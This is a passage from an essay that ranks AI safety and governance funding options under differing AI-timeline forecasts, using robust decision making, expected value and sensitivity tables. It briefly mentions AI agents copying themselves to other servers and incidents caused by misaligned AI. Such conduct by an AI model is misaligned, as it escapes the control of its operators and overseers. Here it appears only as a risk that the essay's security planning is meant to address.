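Some would rank actions without forecasts because forecasts may be too unreliable to use in an expected-value calculation. RAND calls a problem deeply uncertain when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. AI timelines fit this description fairly well, since METR's November findings were very unlikely even under Kokotajlo's model.

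Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making around 2000. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world is changing fast. The method tests plans against many possible futures and looks for the conditions in which each plan fails.

An early climate study shows the steps. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe how David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two:

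1. They built a computer model in which many different people and firms decide how to use energy.
2. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations that represented the possible futures.
3. They identified the five quantities that mattered most to the choice and varied those, holding the rest at their averages.
4. They calculated each policy's regret in every scenario.
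5. They searched the full range of possibilities for cases that would overturn the result.

The study mapped which policy was better under different sets of probabilities instead of choosing one set. It found that the combination was preferable when it was at least moderately likely both that climate damage would be severe and that the economy would depart from standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale. This is a more elaborate version of finding the 55% break-even point.

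*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using the same tools for AI governance, with thousands of scenarios and policies that can adapt as events unfold. A strategy can also aim for robustness without simulations. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keeping as many long-term options open as possible. They advise against focusing on winning the race to advanced AI or restricting its pace.

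Mogensen and Thorstad, two philosophers, raise a difficulty with the claim that robustness avoids probabilities. Suppose an analyst generates 1,000 futures, 300 of them with short timelines, and requires an action to produce at least 5 units of good. The slow action passes in 700 futures and the fast one in 300. If the analyst had generated 600 futures with short timelines, the fast action would pass more often. The number of futures of each kind therefore affects the result as a probability would. According to *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university course notes, Lempert and Michael Schlesinger warned that whoever controls the probability assumptions controls the policy conclusion. That warning also applies to whoever generates the scenarios.

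Requiring a plan to pass in every future avoids counting futures, but it can rule out a good plan that fails in only one far-fetched future. Another approach is to test plans against many probability distributions instead of many futures. Mogensen and Thorstad think this might avoid the difficulty, because perhaps no single distribution is correct. Counting futures looks much more like assigning probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

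They also recommend judging results by a fixed standard, whereas Lempert and colleagues usually look for small regret. A fixed standard doesn't change when someone adds an option, and it suits catastrophes better. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but we would still call the result a catastrophe.

Someone has to choose the standard, and in our example that choice determines which options pass. At 4 units, both the fast action and the split pass, but at 5, only the split does. At 6, all three rows fail, although spending between 60% and 83% of the money on the fast action would pass.

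Writing about climate policy, the philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but he defends the ordinary method of using expected value. His advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values". Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a plan that looks best under one guess at the probabilities could be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude.

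Part of that worry may be about the values. If failing to contain a stolen model would be catastrophic, the fast action should probably score more than 10 in the short scenario. With a score of 40 and a 30% chance of short timelines, its expected value would be 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 4 = 14.8, which still beats the slow action. A planner should therefore check whether the values already reflect how bad the worst outcome is before abandoning expected value for a more cautious rule.

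When probabilities are disputed, a planner can calculate each action's expected value across the whole range of credible probabilities. If one action has the highest expected value throughout, the dispute doesn't affect which action is best. If the best action changes within the range, the planner can look for a mix of actions that gives up little expected value at either end.

### Diminishing returns favour a split

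The calculations so far have assumed that half the money does half the good, so a split could never have the highest expected value, but it can if returns diminish. Suppose spending half the foundation's budget on either action achieves 70% of what the whole budget would. The even split is then worth 7 if timelines are short and 0.7 × (4 + 16) = 14 if they are long. At a 30% chance of short timelines, its expected value is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 14 = 11.9, which is higher than the 11.2 from spending the whole budget on the slow action.

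The best split is usually uneven. If the good done by each action rises with the square root of the money spent on it, the foundation should spend about 21% of its budget on the fast action, for an expected value of 12.6. At a 50% chance of short timelines, the best share rises to 43%. The best split changes gradually with the forecast, instead of the whole budget switching at 55%.

Diminishing returns reduce the loss from a wrong forecast. Suppose the foundation assumes 30% when the correct figure is 70%. With constant returns, it puts everything into the slow action and gets 4.8 units instead of 8.2, a loss of 41%. With square-root returns, it gets 8.0 instead of 9.5, a loss of 15%. Applying expected value to a large budget with realistic returns therefore provides much of what people want from robust rules.

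A small donor should fund whichever kind of action is below its share in the best split, rather than copy that split, because returns depend on everyone's spending. If the best share for fast actions is 21% and other funders already put 40% of the money there, a donor who fully supports the 21% should give everything to slow actions. If others put only 5% into fast actions, the same donor should give everything to fast ones.

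### Hedging, betting and specialising

Ord applies this reasoning to the whole portfolio of work on AI. In his essay for Forethought, he uses "hedging" to mean giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because we are least prepared for them. "Betting" means acting as though AI will come early and neglecting the other possibilities. He recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging to betting.

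A bet on short timelines can do damage if timelines turn out to be long. Ord worries about safety advocates who compromise their principles to please the current leaders of companies and governments, or who make claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens soon. In our example, such damage could reduce the fast action's value in the long scenario from 4 to below zero.

Greenblatt argues in reply that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because he expects such work to remain useful if AI arrives later. In the table, at a 30% chance of short timelines, the fast action would have to be worth almost 12 in the long scenario, instead of 4, to match the slow one. At 50%, which is Greenblatt's figure for fully automated AI research within five years, 6 would be enough. His argument is therefore strong for people who share his forecast and whose work would stay useful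 later, as a security tool might, but weaker for a response plan built around today's companies.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord accepts most of Greenblatt's reasons but says they don't apply to everyone. He thinks Greenblatt is right to work on short timelines, but someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 could reasonably continue. So could the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is looking for safety methods with stronger guarantees than current ones. If governments later wanted to delay superintelligence, a credible safer method would give them a reason to do so.

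Specialising can be better than having everyone hedge, whatever the forecast. Suppose an engineer at an AI company and a student each have one unit of effort:

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer does fast work | 10 | 4 |
| Engineer does slow work | 0 | 4 |
| Student does fast work | 2 | 1 |
| Student does slow work | 0 | 16 |

If the engineer and the student each divide their time equally between fast and slow work, together they achieve 6 units in the short scenario and 12.5 in the long one. If the engineer does only fast work and the student only slow work, they achieve 10 and 20. Specialising is better in both scenarios, so they don't need to agree on a probability. But this works only if somebody checks the total, because a hundred engineers who each make a sensible choice could leave the slow work undone.

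The evidence on how people divide their effort is poor, because it comes from appeals, survey questions and career advice, which influence where people work but don't measure it. Ord bases his suspicion on seeing many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but says he isn't sure, since it is hard to know the full portfolio. Published lists provide another hint, since both *Expert Survey* and the Peregrine interviews asked about results within two years. Career advice is changing as well. In a 2026 interview summarised by Qureshi, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd said that the possible automation of AI research within a few years dramatically changes what people should do with their careers.

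A funder could improve on this by recording the year by which it expects each grant to have delivered half its benefit. Adding up the grant money by year would show whether the funder has spread it across short and long timelines or concentrated it on one. Several funders would have to publish these figures before anyone could judge the field as a whole, and staff time would have to be counted separately.

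Governments are hard to assess too. Ord said in July that they paid substantially too little attention to early arrival, and he considered this a bigger mistake than the safety community's. But RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that American national security circles already treat competition with China as a sprint that will end within a few years, and that they should prepare for a long competition in putting AI to use. Both could be right, because a government trying to win a sprint may be betting on early AI while doing very little to protect itself from the dangers. The White House accord and the December deadline for auditors, which came after Ord's interview, are a modest hedge.

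### How many "no-regret" actions are there?

People who can't agree on a forecast often look for steps that all of them can support. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies and ends with several no-regret steps as a foundation for a comprehensive strategy. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* urges Washington to identify practical steps whether officials are bullish or bearish about the technology.

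The label can mean that, in every scenario, an action is better than nothing or that it is better than any other use of the same resources. The weaker meaning excludes very little. Suppose joint security exercises would do 3 units of good whether timelines are short or long. If they used the foundation's whole budget, their largest regret would be 13, higher than any in the first table. The advisers who gave 20% and 80% would both prefer either the fast or the slow action to the exercises, so the exercises wouldn't even be a good compromise.

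If the exercises cost a tenth of the budget, the foundation would give up at most 1.6 units of other good to gain 3. They would meet the stronger definition at any cost below about 19% of the budget.

Limits on a minister's time can reverse this result. Suppose the exercises cost a tenth of the money but take half the time that a minister can give to AI. The fast and slow actions each need all of that time, and would do half as much good with half of it. Holding the exercises would then gain 3 units but lose 5 if timelines are short, or 8 if they are long, so it would be a mistake in either scenario.

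Many steps aimed at ministers, legislators or chief executives probably fail this test, especially when a report recommends a dozen of them at once. Each may need only a meeting and a signature, but together they can fill the months in which a government could have passed one important law. Steps that a small team can complete alone, such as building a shared library of security tools, are more likely to pass, provided the team has nothing much better to do. Hiring technical staff for a minister's office takes attention at first but may save more later, so whether it passes depends on the timeline. If the new staff need a year to become useful and the important decisions come within six months, hiring them will have used up attention when it was scarcest.

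## Six actions ranked under three timeline forecasts

Six actions from published lists show how a ranking changes with the forecast. Gekker and colleagues propose a shared incident-response playbook, a system for AI companies to share information about threats and incidents, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights. Dickens wants more people to draft safety legislation, and this work could include writing model clauses for legislators to copy. He also likes the idea of banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Chaver writes that Coefficient Giving is interested in paying to train security engineers in AI risk.

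### The playbook and the sharing system

Many groups are already working on incident response for AI. Gekker and colleagues call the work fragmented and advise anyone planning a new project to review what exists first. They still want a tested set of playbooks adopted across the industry. Existing procedures cover data leaks fairly well but largely miss model theft, model tampering and incidents caused by misaligned AI.

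Companies have more reason to want a playbook now that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have all reported cybersecurity incidents this year. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites these incidents as evidence that companies already struggle to monitor and control new models. A small team could write and rehearse a playbook in six months for about $300,000, if the invented project at the start of this comparison is realistic. The team could correct a mistake by publishing a new version the same day. The main danger is that an attacker reads the playbook and learns what the defenders will do.

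In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that partly competes with the sharing system. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that AI companies, banks and utilities would use it to coordinate repairs to software flaws that AI finds. Developers of open-source AI models are also taking part, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

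Gold Eagle's announced purpose is to fix vulnerable software, so a company that discovers a spy among its staff, or an AI agent copying itself to another server, would have to report it elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinates some of the leading AI companies, but Gekker and colleagues find gaps in its membership, depth on security and day-to-day sharing. In the month Gold Eagle was announced, Hersman (2026) was still arguing, in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, for a centre to combine intelligence on AI threats.

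It is also unclear which part of government would work with such a system. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that recommended the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead on protecting AI companies. By November, CISA was not on the White House's AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said that without CISA, the task force could struggle to deal with operators of critical infrastructure.

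Other industries pay for their sharing centres partly through membership fees. A philanthropist would probably have to fund the first few years, at an assumed cost of $10 million, and lawyers would need time to settle antitrust and liability questions before companies shared anything sensitive. Members could close the centre within weeks but couldn't take back what they had already shared. A thief who broke in would find every member's weaknesses in one place, so Gekker and colleagues want the system to have strong security.

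### The hardware module and the engineers

The module would be a sealed device that stores a model's weights and does all computing with them internally. A customer could send it a question and receive an answer, but no command would make it release the weights. Today's confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. The module would replace most of them with a single device with very few other functions.

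No one can build the complete module by the end of 2027. Leading firms estimate that protection against physical tampering by a capable state needs 18 months to four years of development, and Gekker and colleagues expect the module to be several years from production. Engineers would also have to design a chip that can only run models, and a way for outsiders to check that a module is genuine before anyone loads weights onto it. Even a perfect module would not stop an attacker from training a copy on the model's answers.

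Several groups are working on parts of the problem. The SL5 Task Force, which Chaver mentions, consults AI companies and national security officials on protection against the most capable states. Fist and colleagues want American agencies to agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. Companies may not pay for much of this themselves. Kraprayoon (2025) argues in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that defending AI infrastructure against states will probably take years of research, and that companies can fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign of demand.

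None of these sources gives a price, so the $100 million used below is a guess. A company could stop using the modules at any time but would not recover the development cost. Success could cause more lasting harm, because the concentration of power or pre-emptive strike that Chaver warns about would be hard to reverse.

The shortage of people affects the module and most other security projects. Chaver finds that the greatest need is for mid-career engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national security, and for people who know AI hardware well. Heron, an organisation that advises on security careers, already helps some of them move into the field, and Coefficient Giving offers grants to people changing careers.

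The best available cost estimate is for a slightly different programme, a federal fellowship proposed by Kraprayoon. It would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants themselves, or $5–10 million for a pilot, and would support doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and managers of small grants. A course for experienced engineers could be much cheaper per person, and quicker too, since they already know how to secure a network. The organisers could stop after one intake, but they couldn't control where the graduates worked, and some would probably work on making AI more capable instead of more secure.

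### Model clauses

Drafting legislation is cheap because law firms already employ people who do it. Dickens thinks they could do most of the drafting even if they knew little about AI. Legislators often sponsor bills that outsiders have written, and a finished text is easier to support than a general worry about AI. He found only three organisations drafting AI bills, one of which had mostly closed, though he may have missed unpublished work.

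There will soon be more demand for drafts. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Even before the election, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a joint committee on automated AI research. If Congress creates one, its staff will need drafts to work from.

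Two lawyers could draft a useful set of clauses in a few months for perhaps $500,000, but getting a legislature to pass them could take years. Until then, the drafters can change a clause whenever someone finds a flaw. Once several states have copied the clause into law, each has to amend its own law to fix the flaw, so a loophole in a widely copied clause could do more damage than one in an ordinary bill.

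### Proposals to ban recursive self-improvement

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both the Senate and House versions are in committee. The Act would permanently ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a review process running. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

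The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the ban in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that only matches human performance would be illegal under the first description but might be legal under the second.

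Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. The bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

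Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw AI already in use, since the sponsors say that today's models can automate research. The objection is strong because AI now does some of the research at every leading company, and a law that treats a coding assistant the same as a self-improving system gives companies no lawful way to use the coding assistant, which is safer.

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, which might win some Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger Act, so the narrower proposal has the same problem with definitions. Dickens had already accepted that the details still needed work. Dickens favours a ban because he thinks self-improvement is the main way AI could rapidly get out of control, and that banning it would still allow most of the progress people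 care about. Whether it would allow that progress depends on what the drafters prohibit, since the same research assistant could help to design a more capable model or a safer one.

The larger ban has public support. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans backed an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it. Fist and colleagues report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies made a milder request in a July letter, which asked the government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development.

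R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) predicts that the act would severely damage innovation, competition, national security and free speech. President Trump has told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He uses the word for AI in general, so the remark is weak evidence of his view of the technical concept, but he has also rejected further regulation. If he vetoed a ban, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

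The hardest dispute is about China. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, Casar wants to combine the pause with a treaty that each side can verify, while Representative Brett Guthrie doubts that China would limit itself just because America did. Casar replies that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so a pause would slow China too. This is probably true of companies that mainly copy, but it is less reassuring about a Chinese company that can automate its own research, which is the kind a ban on self-improvement would need to stop.

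Fist and colleagues offer an alternative to a ban. The government would decide which kinds of automated research are most dangerous and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. A threshold is easier to adjust than a criminal law, but a company that expects to win the race might ignore a weak incentive.

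A campaign for a narrow ban might cost $5 million, but enforcing the ban would cost the government far more. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI, for work much less demanding than policing a ban. Only another act of Congress could repeal the ban, and by then some researchers might have moved abroad. Even a failed campaign could do harm by using up a session in which Congress might have passed a more modest law.

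### Scoring the six actions

The score combines lead time, leverage, irreversible harm and cost:

**score = (sum over scenarios of (probability × chance of finishing in time × value if finished) − expected irreversible harm) ÷ cost**

Value means the gain beyond what others would achieve anyway. One unit is a tenth of the good the playbook would do if transformative AI arrived at the end of 2027. For the clauses and the ban, "finishing" means having a law in force.

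For each action, the table lists the chance of finishing in time, followed by the action's value if it does. A dagger marks an input based on a source, and the others are illustrative.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 | Cost ($ million) | Expected irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 50%† | 30% | 20% | | |
| Broad forecast | 20%† | 35% | 45% | | |
| Late forecast | 5% | 25% | 70% | | |
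| Playbook | 90% × 10 | 100% × 2 | 100% × 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sharing system | 40% × 80 | 90% × 40 | 90% × 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Hardware module | 0%† × 200 | 70% × 200 | 80% × 200 | 100 | 5 |
| Model clauses | 20% × 20 | 50% × 10 | 50% × 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Engineer training | 25% × 20 | 90% × 40 | 90% × 40 | 7.5† | 0.5 |
| Ban | 5% × 200 | 10% × 100 | 10% × 50 | 5 | 4 |

The 50% is the middle of the range Lifland and colleagues gave in November for expert-level AI before 2028. The 20% is Ord's estimate of the chance of transformative AI within five years, and the rest of the broad forecast roughly fits his median of 2038. The late forecast is a guess consistent with the expert panel's median of 2050. The $7.5 million cost for training is the middle of Kraprayoon's range for a pilot.

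The ban's values assume that a ban in force by the end of 2027 would do 1,000 units of good and that the campaign raises its chance of passing from 4% to 5%. The campaign then deserves a fifth of the credit, or 200 units. The later values use the same share but a smaller benefit, because other people would have more time to find another solution.

In the broad forecast, the playbook's score is (0.20 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.3 = 9.5 units per $1 million. The same calculation for every action gives three rankings:

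| Rank | Early forecast | Broad forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Playbook (17.3) | Playbook (9.5) | Clauses (8.9) |
| 2 | Clauses (8.0) | Clauses (8.6) | Playbook (5.2) |
| 3 | Sharing system (2.8) | Training (3.9) | Training (4.5) |
| 4 | Training (2.7) | Sharing system (2.5) | Sharing system (2.1) |
| 5 | Ban (1.0) | Module (1.2) | Module (1.4) |
| 6 | Module (0.7) | Ban (0.8) | Ban (0.5) |

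The forecast changes the order within three pairs of actions, but no action moves more than one place. The playbook's score falls by more than two thirds between the early and late forecasts, because most of its value depends on an arrival in 2027. The score for the clauses hardly changes, because their value halves at the later dates while their chance of becoming law in time rises from 20% to 50%.

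### Changing one input at a time

To test the rankings, we can halve or double one input at a time for each action under each forecast. The inputs are the action's cost, its values, its chance of finishing by 2027, its later chances (capped at 100%) and its expected harm. The playbook and the clauses always stay in the top three, and the module and the ban always rank fourth or lower. Under the early forecast, the playbook stays first and the clauses second in every test.

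The order within each pair is much less certain. The second column of the table below shows how likely a 2027 arrival must be for the first action to rank higher, assuming the two later dates keep their relative probabilities from the broad forecast. The third column gives the input that most affects each pair's order and a change in that input large enough to reverse it.

| Pair | Chance of a 2027 arrival needed | Most sensitive input |
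|---|---|---|
| Playbook ahead of clauses | Above 17% | The playbook's value: 10% lower reverses the broad forecast |
| Ban ahead of module | Above 40% | The ban's value: 18% lower reverses the early forecast |
| Sharing system ahead of training | Above 49% | The sharing system's value: 6% lower reverses the early forecast |

The order within all three pairs is most sensitive to value, which nobody has measured for any of these actions. A funder who chose the sharing system because it leads 2.8 to 2.7 would be relying on an invented value estimate being accurate to within 6%.

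Cost affects the order of two of the pairs almost as much. If training cost $5 million, the bottom of Kraprayoon's range for a pilot, it would score 4.0 under the early forecast and overtake the sharing system. At $10 million, the top of the range, it would score 2.0. This is the best-sourced cost in the table, but the range is too wide to show which of the two should come first.

Only the ban's score can turn negative in these tests. If its expected harm doubled from 4 units to 8, it would score slightly below zero under the broad and late forecasts and only 0.2 under the early one. If its value doubled instead, it would rise to fourth under the early forecast. To rank first under that forecast, it would have to be just over ten times as valuable as the table assumes. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement will probably kill everyone may well believe a ban is that valuable, and the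 formula can't prove them wrong.

The module's chance for 2027 also needs a separate check, because it is zero and doubling it has no effect. Ord's 20% covers arrivals up to 2031, when the module might be ready, but the broad forecast treats them all as happening in 2027. Giving the module a 30% chance in that scenario raises its score from 1.2 to 1.3 under the broad forecast. Under the early forecast, its score would almost equal the ban's.

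### Cost, budget and overlap

The two cheapest actions rank first and second under every forecast, mainly because costs vary far more than benefits. The module costs more than 300 times as much as the playbook, but under the broad forecast its expected benefit after subtracting harm is only about 40 times as large. If the actions were ranked by total benefit instead, the module would come first under every forecast, and the playbook would come last under the broad and late forecasts.

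With $1 million, the playbook and the clauses are the obvious purchases. Under the broad forecast, a funder with $100 million could buy either the module, which yields 116 units, or the other five actions, which together yield about 65 units and cost $23.3 million. The five are the better choice only if the remaining $76.7 million would do at least 51 units of good elsewhere, which is less than 0.7 units per $1 million. The choice therefore depends on opportunities outside these six.

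The formula also scores each action as though it were the only one. But engineers from the training programme might work on the module. If they raised its later chances of success by five percentage points, they would add 8 units under the broad forecast, and training's score would rise from 3.9 to 5.0. This gain would require someone to fund the module too. Similarly, a good model clause could supply the definition of recursive self-improvement that Casar's proposal lacks, which might make a ban less harmful even if the clause didn't help the ban pass.

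Changing several inputs together can move an action much further in the ranking than changing one. Suppose the playbook duplicates existing work, which halves its value, and also costs twice as much because the companies want their own lawyers involved. Its score under the broad forecast falls from 9.5 to 2.3, behind both training and the sharing system. A funder could check both assumptions before paying for anything by reading existing playbooks and asking two AI companies what they would need before joining an exercise.
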